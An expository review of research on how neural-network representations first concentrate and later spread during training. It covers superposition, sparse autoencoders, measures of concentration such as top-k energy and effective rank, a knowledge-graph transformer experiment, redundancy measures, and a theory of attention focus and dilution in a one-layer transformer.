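# How features form early in training and later spread across more of a neural network

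## What it means for a representation to be concentrated or spread out

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. In the process, the network comes to represent properties of its input, such as whether a word is a verb or whether an image contains a curve. Several studies have reported that a representation forms early in a few neurons or directions, and that many more carry it later, when the network already performs well. Others have found the reverse order, or that the number of directions goes up and down. Comparing these results requires defining some terms, especially "spread", which has at least three different meanings.

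### Training, neurons and features

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as alternating between two operations. A linear map computes weighted sums of the incoming numbers, and a simple nonlinear function then acts on each sum. Each sum belongs to one neuron, and its value for a given input is that neuron's activation. A layer with *d* neurons therefore turns every input into a list of *d* numbers, which is a point, or vector, in *d*-dimensional space.

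The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. At each training step, an algorithm calculates a small change to every weight that would lower the loss, then makes that change. Many training runs also use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, unless the rest of the loss pushes the weight back up. Weight decay can therefore keep changing a network after its answers have stopped improving.

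Researchers study training after the fact using saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can't observe what happened before the earliest one. Wilam (2026) faced this limit in *Representational drift in a code model*, a study of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for program code. The model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, lasted nearly half a million steps. The earliest available checkpoint came only 0.2% of the way through, but the features had already formed. For 167 of the 169 pieces of Python grammar that Wilam tracked, 5% of the neurons already accounted for half of the measured response.

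A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that a strict definition is hard to give and offers three working ones. It is more definite that a feature usually corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The direction may line up with a single neuron or involve hundreds, so counting the neurons that carry a representation is different from counting the directions that carry it.

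A layer can also represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. In two dimensions, red and blue can each have their own axis, but that leaves no way to represent any shade of green. Three directions at 120 degrees to one another can represent red, green and blue, but some colours become ambiguous. For example, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point. If colours can mix at most two of the three, salmon is excluded because it mixes all three, and the ambiguity disappears. Superposition works for the same reason when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input.

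Overlap makes single neurons hard to interpret, since each responds to several unrelated things. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to understand. It rewrites each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, the dictionary. In the version that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, the equations are

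$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of dictionary entry *i*, $z_i$ is how strongly that entry is present, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers $\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |z_i|$. The squared difference keeps the reconstruction $x'$ close to the original $x$, while the penalty on the $z_i$ drives most of them to zero. A larger α gives a sparser description.

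Sparse autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce unrelated lists of features, and matching the features across lists is laborious. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it is a single sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints or layers at once, so they all share one list of features.

Behaviour sometimes changes abruptly during training. In grokking, the best-known example, accuracy on unseen examples suddenly rises long after accuracy on the training examples has become nearly perfect. A progress measure is a quantity that changes steadily while the behaviour still appears unchanged, as restricted and excluded loss do in networks that learn modular addition. The lead time is the number of training steps between such a signal and the change in behaviour. Some internal changes have no lead time. When Bereska and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo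 53, its effective number of dictionary features fell sharply just as the network began to generalise, so the drop could not have been used to predict the transition.

### The pattern as a testable claim

The testable claim is that a representation forms early in training and that more components carry it later, while performance holds steady or improves. "Forms" means that researchers can measure the representation and the network already uses it. "Component" means a neuron, a coordinate of an activation vector, a direction, a frequency or a dictionary feature, depending on the study.

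The claim requires that accuracy not fall as the representation spreads out, because activations might also become more even in a network that is forgetting what it learned. The claim fails wherever concentration never falls, concentration falls only when accuracy also falls, or the representation starts spread out and later becomes concentrated.

In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial collection of facts. In the largest one, activation first concentrated on a small share of the coordinates while accuracy rose, then spread more evenly while accuracy stayed high. They interpret the later stage as consolidation, with the same knowledge now held across more coordinates. This is plausible, but it goes beyond their measurement, which tracks how evenly activation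 is distributed and not what information it carries.

This sequence differs in large language models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed two publicly released model families through pretraining. The number of directions in use fell, rose and then fell again, and the final fall coincided with better performance on downstream tasks.

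It would be premature to call this a contradiction. The evidence comes from separate literatures, including interpretability research, work on image models that learn without labels, and neuroscience, and each brought its own definition of concentration. Four questions make the cases easier to compare:

1. What forms early?
2. What does it later spread across?
3. Does training spread old information, or add new information?
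4. Does this happen before or after the network's behaviour changes?

Even if spreading reliably accompanies a jump in accuracy, it could serve as a warning only if it starts before the jump.

### Copying, sharing and adding

Suppose ten neurons responded to some material early in training and forty respond to it later. One explanation is that the network now holds the same information in more places. Trained networks do contain a lot of duplication. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) describes a test on ResNet50, an image-recognition network, that trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations) on a random 20% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer. On a new image task, the probe's accuracy came within 5% of that of a probe on the whole layer. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025)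 reports a stronger form of duplication in wide image networks, whose last-layer neurons tend to split into groups that carry identical information and differ only by independent noise.

Both results come from fully trained networks, so they show that copies exist but not when they formed. *Shannon observables* (2025) gives more direct evidence about training because it follows a network as it learns to represent handwritten digits. As the network learned, information about which digit was present became more redundant across neurons and depended less on any particular neuron.

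In sharing, by contrast, more features divide up a fixed number of dimensions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself, and prove that the capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than the layer's number of dimensions. In the colour example, red and blue on separate axes have a capacity of 1 each. When green is added and the three colours are placed 120 degrees apart, red and blue each drop to two thirds, green also has two thirds, and the total is still 2.

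A representation may also spread out because the network learns something new and represents it in directions it had hardly used, while the old features stay as they were. Li and colleagues found that during the middle stage of pretraining, when the number of directions rises, the model's predictions increasingly match the statistics of short word sequences in its training data. That looks more like new learning than like old features spreading into new directions, though the timing alone doesn't settle it.

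Only copying and sharing redistribute anything. Adding makes the network's activity as a whole more spread out, but no existing representation has moved.

A rising feature count is compatible with all three. If a sparse autoencoder finds 100 active features at one checkpoint and 150 at a later one, the extra 50 could be duplicates of information the network already had, because autoencoder training doesn't guarantee one entry per piece of information. They could also be features that share dimensions already in use, or new features in unused dimensions. Or they could be artefacts. Bereska and colleagues warn that one feature of the network can split into several dictionary entries, which inflates the count. The size of the dictionary affects how often this happens.

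Researchers need other kinds of evidence to tell these explanations apart. If training has copied the information, they should be able to delete some of the parts of the network that carry it and still read it from the rest. If features have come to share parts of the network, the directions of the old features should overlap more than before, and the features should interfere more when they occur together. If the network has added features, deleting the new ones should harm new abilities and leave old ones mostly intact. Few studies include all of these tests.

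Training can also change *which* components carry a representation without changing how many do. Wilam defined the carriers of each piece of Python grammar as the 5% of neurons that respond to it most, which fixes their number at 7,373. Only 14% of the carriers measured after 4% of training were still carriers at the end. Wilam could test behaviour at positions covering 16 of the 169 pieces of grammar, and the loss stayed flat at most of those positions over the same period. Removing the old carriers from the final model did damage that Wilam could not distinguish from the effect of removing random neurons. Neuroscientists call this turnover representational drift. Someone who counted every neuron that had ever carried a feature would see the total climb and could mistake drift for spreading.

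### Three ways to measure concentration

Top-k energy describes a single activation vector. Jin and colleagues square every coordinate of the vector *h* and ask what share of the total belongs to the largest *k* percent of coordinates:

$$E_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k(h)} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2},$$

where $T_k(h)$ is the set of the largest *k* percent of coordinates, ignoring signs. Take a vector with ten coordinates, one equal to 3 and the others equal to 1. The largest coordinate contributes 9 to a total of 18, so the top-10% energy is 0.5. A perfectly even vector would give 0.1. Doubling every coordinate changes nothing, because the measure is a ratio.

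Effective rank and participation ratio usually describe a whole set of activation vectors, one for each of many inputs. Together the vectors form a cloud of points. One can find the direction in which the cloud varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on through all *d* dimensions. (In technical terms these are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.) If the variances along these directions are $v_1, \dots, v_d$, each direction's share is $p_i = v_i / \sum_j v_j$. The entropy-based effective rank that Li and colleagues use is

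$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

and the participation ratio is the inverse of the sum of the squared shares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

An ordinary count of dimensions is a poor measure of how concentrated a representation is. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives the example of a signal that formally occupies ten dimensions but has 95% of its variance in two. For most purposes, that signal is closer to two-dimensional than ten-dimensional.

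If four directions have variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.940, and its exponential is about 2.56. The squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so the participation ratio is 1/0.52, or about 1.92. Four equal shares of 0.25 give 4 on both measures.

| Variance shares | Directions with any variance | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
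|---|---|---|---|
| One share of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| Four shares of 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One share of 0.5 and 500 shares of 0.001 | 501 | 44.7 | 3.99 |

Bereska and colleagues point out that the measures in these columns belong to one family, which ecologists use to count the species in a habitat. They differ in how much weight they give to rare species or, here, to weak directions. A plain count weights every direction equally, effective rank gives weak directions less weight, and participation ratio gives them less still. The participation ratio therefore never exceeds the effective rank, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows, and the two are equal when all the nonzero shares are equal.

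Effective rank and participation ratio often move together in practice. The bottom row of the table shows a case where they don't, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that this is because entropy is more sensitive to a long tail of small variances. If training built up such a tail, effective rank would rise a lot while participation ratio barely changed.

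Measures with the same name can be computed differently. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, apply the entropy formula to the singular values of the matrix of activations, which correspond to the square roots of the variances. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, which raises the effective rank in the example from 2.56 to about 3.58. Li and colleagues also call their measure RankMe, but they use the variances themselves. Trends over training may well be similar in both versions, but the absolute values are not comparable.

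### Why the choice of axes matters

Top-k energy depends on the choice of coordinate axes. In two dimensions, the vector (1, 0) has all of its energy in its largest coordinate. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.707, 0.707), which has half of its energy in each coordinate, so the largest coordinate's share drops from 1 to 0.5. The rotated vector has the same length and still points in a single direction.

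Such a rotation does not change the effective rank. Suppose that a network's activations are always either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). All the variance lies along one line, so the effective rank is 1. The rotation makes the line diagonal, but all the variance still lies along it. The participation ratio also stays the same, since both measures depend only on the variance shares, which a rotation does not change.

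Whether this is a defect of top-k energy depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in its design makes the individual coordinates special. Applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately does this, and features then tend somewhat to line up with neurons. In such a layer it makes sense to ask how many coordinates carry a representation. Other parts of a network have no special coordinates, so one could rotate their activations, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get exactly the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Jin and colleagues measure the residual stream at the last layer, so a fall in top-k energy there could mean that the network has come to use more directions, or only that its activations have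 rotated relative to the coordinates.

Jin and colleagues use the name "effective rank" for a different quantity, which does not remove the doubt because it depends on the axes just as top-k energy does. They compute it from the squared coordinates of one vector, instead of from variances over many inputs, and divide by the number of dimensions. The vector (1, 0) scores 0.5 and its rotated copy scores 1.

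Even without a rotation, each vector in a set can be concentrated while the set is spread out, or the other way around. In a layer with four coordinates, each input might activate exactly one of them, positively or negatively, with all eight possibilities equally common. Each vector is then as concentrated as possible, with a top-25% energy of 1, but the set has an effective rank of 4, the maximum. In another layer, every activation might be (1, 1, 1, 1) or its negative. Each vector is then perfectly even, with a top-25% energy of 0.25, but the set has an effective rank of 1.

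Jin and colleagues report that activations become less concentrated late in training, while Li and colleagues report that late pretraining compresses variance into fewer directions. Both can be right, because their models and data differ and because the two measurements could move in opposite directions even on the same network.

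## A transformer trained on a synthetic knowledge graph: activations concentrate, then spread

Jin and colleagues came across the pattern of activations concentrating and then spreading while studying how a language model's activations depend on the difficulty of a question. In fully trained models, harder inputs produced more concentrated activations in the last layer. They trained a model on artificial facts to find out how this relation arises. That experiment is the most direct observation of the pattern.

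### Difficulty and concentration in trained models

All the main measurements use the last hidden state, the vector that the final layer produces at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, top-10% energy rose with difficulty across the five levels of 500 mathematics problems, with a correlation above 0.89. Energy also became more concentrated when the researchers added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, lengthened the background text, or supplied text that contradicted what the model had learned.

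These are trends in averages. Across individual problems from a larger math collection, the correlation between difficulty and top-5% energy was only 0.13 in a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.27 in a model half that size.

Jin and colleagues explain the relation by familiarity. They propose that training teaches a model to spread its activation widely for patterns it has mastered, while activation for unfamiliar inputs stays concentrated. If so, activation for a pattern should become less concentrated as the model learns it, and a training run on controlled data can test that.

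### Artificial facts and three kinds of test

Each fact in the training data links two entities by a relation, and appears as a short string such as "Q17 P4 Q52". The model reads the string one character at a time and learns to predict the next character. Some facts are random. Others follow from logical rules of the form

$$r_3(x,z) \Leftarrow r_1(x,y) \wedge r_2(y,z),$$

which means that if *x* has relation $r_1$ to *y*, and *y* has relation $r_2$ to *z*, then *x* has relation $r_3$ to *z*. In a family tree, for example, a parent's sister is an aunt. The rules in the experiment vary in length, and the training set mixes random facts with derived ones. The researchers removed all other facts from the graph, so that the test answers could not leak into training.

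The easy test set contains facts from the training set, so it tests memory. The medium and hard sets contain derived facts that the model has not seen. Surprisingly, the medium facts need rules of at least three steps, while the hard ones need only one or two. Jin and colleagues explain that short rules apply so broadly in this graph that a question often has several competing valid answers, while long rules usually leave only one or a few.

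The models have between 0.02 and 1.34 billion parameters. The largest has 32 layers, and its last hidden state has 2,048 coordinates, so the top 5% is about 102 coordinates.

### The rise and fall

The researchers followed the largest model for 5,000 training steps and measured it every 200. Top-5% energy rose from about 0.275 to about 0.32 while accuracy climbed from about 10% to above 60%. Top-5% energy then fell to about 0.278, while accuracy stayed near 75 to 80%.

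Jin and colleagues report a peak of 0.318 near step 1,300 in one place and 0.315 near step 1,400 in another. They measured every 200 steps, so the safest estimate is that the peak falls between steps 1,200 and 1,400. The small difference in height doesn't affect the argument.

On its face, this fits the testable claim, because concentration falls and accuracy does not. Most of the improvement in accuracy came before the spreading, so the spreading could not have been used to predict it.

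Activation concentration also rose and then fell in the 0.17-billion-parameter model. Jin and colleagues report no clear trend in smaller models, but they are referring to how concentration relates to difficulty. After 2,500 steps, top-5% energy in the largest model was 0.296 on easy facts and 0.301 on hard ones, while the gap in the smaller models was at most 0.0015. Jin and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the capacity for such complex data.

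### A theory of the two phases

The paper's appendix offers a mathematical explanation in a simplified setting. It follows the average absolute size of the activations over *n* training examples and *d* coordinates:

$$N = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d} |h_{i,j}|.$$

(The proof uses a slightly smoothed version of the absolute value, which the formulas here leave out.) The theory assumes that the activation vector $h_i$ of each example changes during training according to

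$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} K_{ik}\, g_k - \lambda h_i + r_i .$$

The vector $g_k$ is the direction in which the loss on example *k* rises fastest, so training moves activations the opposite way. The number $K_{ik}$ measures how strongly training on example *k* moves the activations of example *i*. These numbers form a grid called a kernel, and describing training with this kernel is the main simplification. The term $-\lambda h_i$ represents weight decay, which pulls every activation towards zero, and $r_i$ is whatever the simplified model leaves out.

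The early contraction comes from weight decay. The network turns activations into scores for the possible answers by multiplying them by a matrix of output weights, *W*, and the loss can affect the activations only through *W*:

$$g_k = W^{\top}(p_k - e_k).$$

Here $p_k$ lists the probabilities that the network gives to each answer, and $e_k$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. When *W* is close to zero, as it may be early in training, $g_k$ is small however wrong the answers are, and weight decay dominates. If *B* is an upper limit on how fast the other two terms can raise *N*, then

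$$N(t) \le N(0)\,e^{-\lambda t} + \frac{B}{\lambda}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\big).$$

*N* therefore has to fall for as long as it is above $B/\lambda$.

The later growth requires stronger assumptions. A share of the training examples must remain hard, so that the network keeps giving substantial probability to wrong answers, and most of that probability must go to a single wrong answer. Training on one example must have little effect on the others. The change in activations that would favour the right answer over this wrong one must also mostly match the activations' current signs, making positive ones more positive and negative ones more negative. If these assumptions hold and *N* is low enough for the push from training to exceed weight decay, *N* must grow.

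The result depends mostly on the assumption about signs, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a push that agrees in sign with the activations makes them larger almost by definition. The theory also doesn't show that training must reach the second phase. Jin and colleagues prove that *N* falls under one set of conditions and rises under another, and they state that a full fall and rise follows only if training meets both in turn.

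This theory probably does not explain the experiment. In the theory, weight decay is the sole cause of the first phase, but according to the appendix, training used no weight decay. As λ goes to zero, the upper limit on *N* becomes $N(0) + Bt$, which allows *N* to grow from the start.

The theory is also about the size of activations, which top-5% energy does not measure. The reported totals may not measure it either. Dividing them by the number of coordinates gives an average absolute activation between 0.78 and 0.81 in every model. Random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 would give 0.80. This suggests that the researchers took the activations after the transformer's final normalisation step, which rescales each vector to a standard length. If so, the measurements would not show uniform shrinking.

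Lastly, in the theory, the examples that the network still gets wrong drive the growth, whereas in the familiarity explanation spreading is a sign of mastery.

### Does the fall mean that knowledge has spread?

If all 2,048 coordinates of a vector are independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest 5% hold about 0.279 of the energy. The model's share started near this level, rose to four percentage points above it, and was close to it again at step 5,000, so the trained network was almost the same as the untrained one by this measure. Even at the peak, the largest 5%, about 102 coordinates, held less than a third of the energy, so the representation was far from concentrated in a few neurons.

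Randomly rotating almost any vector would also be expected to bring its concentration to the random level, even if the vector comes from a set that uses very few directions. The late fall in concentration could therefore reflect a rotation instead of a spread over more directions, and none of the paper's measures of concentration can rule that out.

Activations spread by about the same amount on easy and hard test facts, which seems to fit a change affecting all inputs alike better than the familiarity explanation. Between steps 1,500 and 2,500, top-5% energy fell from 0.303 to 0.296 on the easy facts and from 0.308 to 0.301 on the hard facts, although accuracy on the hard facts barely moved (from 37% to 38%). If activations spread because the network has mastered the material, they should have spread less on the facts it still usually got wrong.

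The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is one candidate for such a change. In the stated training setup, it rises over the first 20% of training and then declines, so in a 5,000-step run it would have peaked at step 1,000, shortly before concentration did. Jin and colleagues don't report a run with a different schedule, so it is hard to say whether the timing is a coincidence.

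They also followed only the final layer through training, because the relation with difficulty is clearest there. Other layers can behave differently. In a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation between difficulty and top-5% energy was 0.27 in the last layer but −0.07 in layer 8. Knowledge could have moved between layers during training without these measurements showing it.

An ablation, which deletes part of a network to see what stops working, would be the most informative test. One could set the 102 largest coordinates to zero at the peak, do the same at the end of training, and compare how much accuracy drops. If the same knowledge had spread, the deletion should do less damage at the end. Jin and colleagues report no such test, so it remains open whether any piece of information spread to more places.

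### Measuring redundancy directly

Information theory offers a way to ask where the information is. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the activations of *n* neurons, *X* all of them together, and *Y* the correct label of an image. *Shannon observables* defines two averages:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)},$$

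where $X_{-i}$ means every neuron except *i*. Redundancy, $\bar r$, is the number of single neurons from which one could read a typical piece of the information. Vulnerability, $\bar v$, is the number of neurons whose loss would each destroy it.

The study used small networks that classify handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of five neurons each. Redundancy rose sharply in all three layers during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). In the two deeper layers, it then dipped and rose again. Vulnerability fell over training in every layer of all ten networks.

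Unlike the transformer experiment, this one tested the effect of deleting neurons. Silencing a single neuron in a trained network lowered test accuracy by between 2.8% and 16.9% on average, depending on the layer, and silencing neurons with higher vulnerability scores tended to lower it more (a rank correlation of 0.72). The researchers also trained networks while silencing one random neuron in a layer at every pass. This cut that layer's vulnerability roughly a hundredfold, and silencing one of its neurons after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3%. The researchers ran these deletion tests only on trained networks, so the evidence that redundancy grows during training comes from the information measures. Unlike top-5% energy, those measures track which label the neurons carry information about.

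An earlier study of the same kind of network seems to point the other way. *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations* (2022) introduces representational complexity, the number of neurons that one must read together to recover a typical piece of information about the label. This number falls towards one during training, so the label becomes readable from single neurons. That sounds like concentration. Three ways of storing one bit in three neurons show why both findings can hold:

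| How the neurons hold the bit | Neurons one must read together | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combination of all three reveals it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One neuron holds it and the others hold nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three hold a copy | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Representational complexity is the same in the last two rows, even though the bit is in a single place in one and everywhere in the other. The digit networks moved towards the last row, as more neurons came to carry the label and the label became easier to read from each one alone. This copying is better evidence for redistribution than anything in the transformer experiment. It only partly matches the pattern, though, because redundancy was already rising in the first epoch, with no concentrated stage before it.

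Larger networks don't necessarily show a second rise. *Shannon observables* also examines a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces and has up to 2,048 activations in a layer. When its bottleneck had 128 neurons, redundancy increased within the first epoch in all but one layer and then stayed mostly constant, while vulnerability was close to zero throughout. The final layer of the largest knowledge-graph transformer also has 2,048 coordinates, so researchers could round its activations to a few levels, as the face study did, and try the same redundancy calculation on its checkpoints.

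## Attention in a one-layer transformer: focus on frequent tokens, then dilution

It remains unclear why activations in the knowledge-graph transformer concentrated and then spread. Causes are easier to find in a smaller model. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a transformer simple enough for equations to describe much of its training. The model's attention first concentrates on the most frequent token and later shifts away from it.

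### The data and the network

The training sequences come from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. With probability ρ, the chain repeats the current token. Otherwise, it picks a token at random according to a fixed list of frequencies, π. Over a long sequence, each token appears as often as π specifies. In most of the analysis, one token is frequent and all the others are equally rare. With four tokens, for example, the frequent one could have a frequency of 0.75 and the other three 1/12 each. If ρ is 0.8, as in the experiments, the frequent token follows itself 95% of the time.

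The network has three parts. An embedding gives each token a vector. Attention then computes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions in the sequence, and an output matrix turns this average into scores for the next token.

The attention weights depend on two further matrices. One turns the embedding of the last token into a vector called a query, and the other turns the embedding at each position into a vector called a key. A position's attention score is the inner product of its key with the query. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the attention weights. If all the scores are zero, every position has the same weight. In the example, the frequent token then gets 75% of the attention, only because it fills 75% of the positions.

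The theory assumes very long sequences, unlimited data, and training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. All the weights start as random numbers with a very small typical size, ε.

### Saddle points

At a critical point, the loss has zero slope in every direction, so gradient flow stops there. A saddle point is a critical point from which the loss still falls in some directions, as the ground does from a mountain pass. A network that starts near a saddle leaves it slowly, because the slope nearby is almost zero.

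Linearization describes how the network leaves the saddle. Close to the saddle, the slope is roughly proportional to the distance from it, and the network's displacement can be split into directions that evolve independently. In a direction with growth rate μ, a displacement of size ε becomes $\varepsilon e^{\mu t}$ after time *t*, so it grows if μ is positive and shrinks if μ is negative. With μ = 1, a displacement of 0.001 takes about 6.9 units of time to reach 1, and a displacement of 0.000001 takes twice as long. Small initial weights therefore cause long plateaus and give the fastest-growing direction time to get far ahead of the others.

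### The embeddings collapse onto one line

The first saddle is the point where all the weights are zero. Near it, the embeddings and the output matrix reinforce each other in only one direction. Chen and colleagues prove that the embedding of each token *i* approaches $\gamma_i\,\alpha$, where α is a vector shared by all tokens and $\gamma_i$ is proportional to the token's frequency. They call this collapse condensation. In the example, the coefficients are 9 for the frequent token and 1 for each of the three rare tokens, up to a common scale.

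Attention barely changes in this stage. The attention scores are products of the embeddings with the query and key matrices, and while all of these are tiny, changing the scores hardly affects the loss.

The vector α comes from the random initial weights and generally involves all the coordinates, so the effective rank of the embeddings would fall to about 1 while top-k energy might not change at all. (Large language models also go through an early fall in the number of directions they use, though not necessarily for the same reason.)

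The embeddings and output weights keep growing along this line until the network approaches a second saddle. There, the network gives each possible next token a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of the current token.

### Attention grows and focuses on the frequent token

At the second saddle, the embeddings and output weights have no growing direction, but the attention weights have one. Its growth rate is proportional to ρ. If ρ were zero, the next token would not depend on the current one and there would be nothing left to learn.

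When the current token is *i*, the attention score of a position holding token *j* is $\eta\,\gamma_i\gamma_j$, where η measures the overall strength of attention. If the current token is rare, the frequent token scores 9η and each rare token scores η. If the current token is frequent, those scores are 81η and 9η. Attention therefore moves towards the frequent token in both cases, but more strongly in the second. This difference makes the network's prediction depend on the current token, and in the right direction, since tokens tend to repeat.

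Chen and colleagues show that if η kept growing while the embeddings stayed fixed, all the attention would end up on the frequent token.

### Redistribution weakens the focus

The embeddings also change. Growing attention alters their loss gradient, which pushes the frequent token's coefficient, $\gamma_f$, up and each rare token's coefficient, $\gamma_r$, down. These pushes sum to zero across all tokens, so the feedback moves "mass" from the rare tokens to the frequent one.

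The mass-redistribution theorem describes the result near the second saddle. For *V* tokens, of which the frequent one has frequency $\pi_f$,

$$(1-\pi_f)\,\gamma_f(t) - (V-1)\,\pi_f\,\gamma_r(t) = C\,(e^{ct}-1),$$

where *C* and *c* are positive and *t* is the time since the network reached the saddle. With four tokens, the left side is $0.25\,\gamma_f - 2.25\,\gamma_r$. At the saddle it equals 0.25 × 9 − 2.25 × 1 = 0, and then it grows exponentially.

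This weighted contrast is zero when the coefficients are proportional to the token frequencies, so it measures only departures from that proportion. If the frequent token's coefficient then rises by 1.5 and those of the three rare tokens each fall by 0.5, the contrast becomes 1.5, the total amount moved.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the two coefficients cannot move in the same direction. A step in their proof supports this by showing that attention pushes the two coefficients in opposite directions. Growth in the contrast would not be enough to establish it, since the contrast would also grow if $\gamma_f$ rose by 10 and $\gamma_r$ by 1.

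To see why this undoes the focus, let ξ be the share of attention that goes to the frequent token when the current token is rare. The formula for the attention weights gives

$$\ln\frac{\xi}{1-\xi} = \ln\frac{\pi_f}{1-\pi_f} + \eta\,\gamma_r\,(\gamma_f-\gamma_r).$$

The first term on the right is the 75% that the frequent token would get anyway, and the second is the focus. Because the second term contains $\gamma_r$ as a factor, it vanishes when the rare tokens' coefficient reaches zero, however strong attention has become. If $\gamma_r$ becomes negative, the term changes sign and attention moves away from the frequent token. With η held at 0.25, the shares are:

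| Frequent token's coefficient | Each rare token's coefficient | Contrast | Share of a rare token's attention on the frequent token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 96% |
| 10.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 12 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| 13.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 34% |

In reality, η grows at the same time. Close to the saddle, its growth matters more, so the focus still strengthens there. The focus weakens only after the coefficients have changed a lot, and by then the linear approximation behind the theorem may no longer hold. The theorem identifies what drives dilution but does not prove that dilution must occur.

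### A new direction opens

To show where redistribution can lead, Chen and colleagues construct another critical point for three tokens. At this point, the rare tokens' coefficient is negative and η is large. Almost all attention goes to the frequent token when it is the current token, and to rare tokens when the current token is rare.

The network can now distinguish the frequent token from the rare ones, but not the rare ones from each other. After a rare token in the four-token example, it would correctly give the frequent token a 15% chance. It would give each of the three rare tokens a 28% chance, even though the chain repeats the current token 82% of the time.

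If the rare tokens are all equally frequent, training can stall at this point because the linearized equations have no growing direction that separates them. If one rare token is instead slightly more frequent, by δ, and another is less frequent by the same amount, a direction off the original line grows at a rate proportional to δ. Any instability along the line is at most of order δ², which is much smaller (0.0004 if δ is 0.02), so the embeddings leave the line and the network gains a second direction.

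The proof covers only three tokens and one cycle, and it needs an extra condition to ensure that two terms do not cancel. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the cycle then restarts among the remaining tokens, with the next most frequent token taking the place of the most frequent one.

### How well the experiments match

The synthetic experiment used four tokens with frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, so the rare tokens were far from equally frequent. (An appendix instead describes frequencies that halve from one token to the next.) The researchers generated 100,000 sequences of 20 tokens and trained a network with 256-dimensional embeddings. They used Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, instead of gradient flow.

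The measurements covered the similarity between weight vectors, the lengths and directions of the embeddings, and the attention between every pair of tokens. The stages appeared in the predicted order. First, the embeddings and output weights collapsed onto one direction while the attention weights still looked random. Between steps 350 and 550, attention to the most frequent token rose for every current token. After that, the most frequent token's attention concentrated on itself, while the other tokens' attention to it declined and their embeddings shrank. The weights still had a single direction at this point, and the rarer tokens' embeddings grew in new directions only later.

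The pattern also repeated while the network learned the second most frequent token, with the embeddings of the two rarest tokens shrinking and then growing again. This repetition is the best evidence for a cycle, which the theory does not prove.

Chen and colleagues then trained the same architecture on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. They followed the three most frequent tokens and three randomly chosen tokens of medium frequency. In one WikiText example, attention from the token "continue" was diluted at first, then focused on whitespace, spread out again, and settled on "continue" itself. The embedding of whitespace grew throughout, while those of other tokens shrank for a time. Results on TinyStories were similar.

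The theory matches real text only qualitatively. Even the most frequent tokens' embeddings sometimes shrank, contrary to its prediction. Chen and colleagues attribute this to variation between batches of text. The evidence comes from a handful of tokens, and the plotted lengths and attention weights do not directly test whether the contrast grows exponentially.

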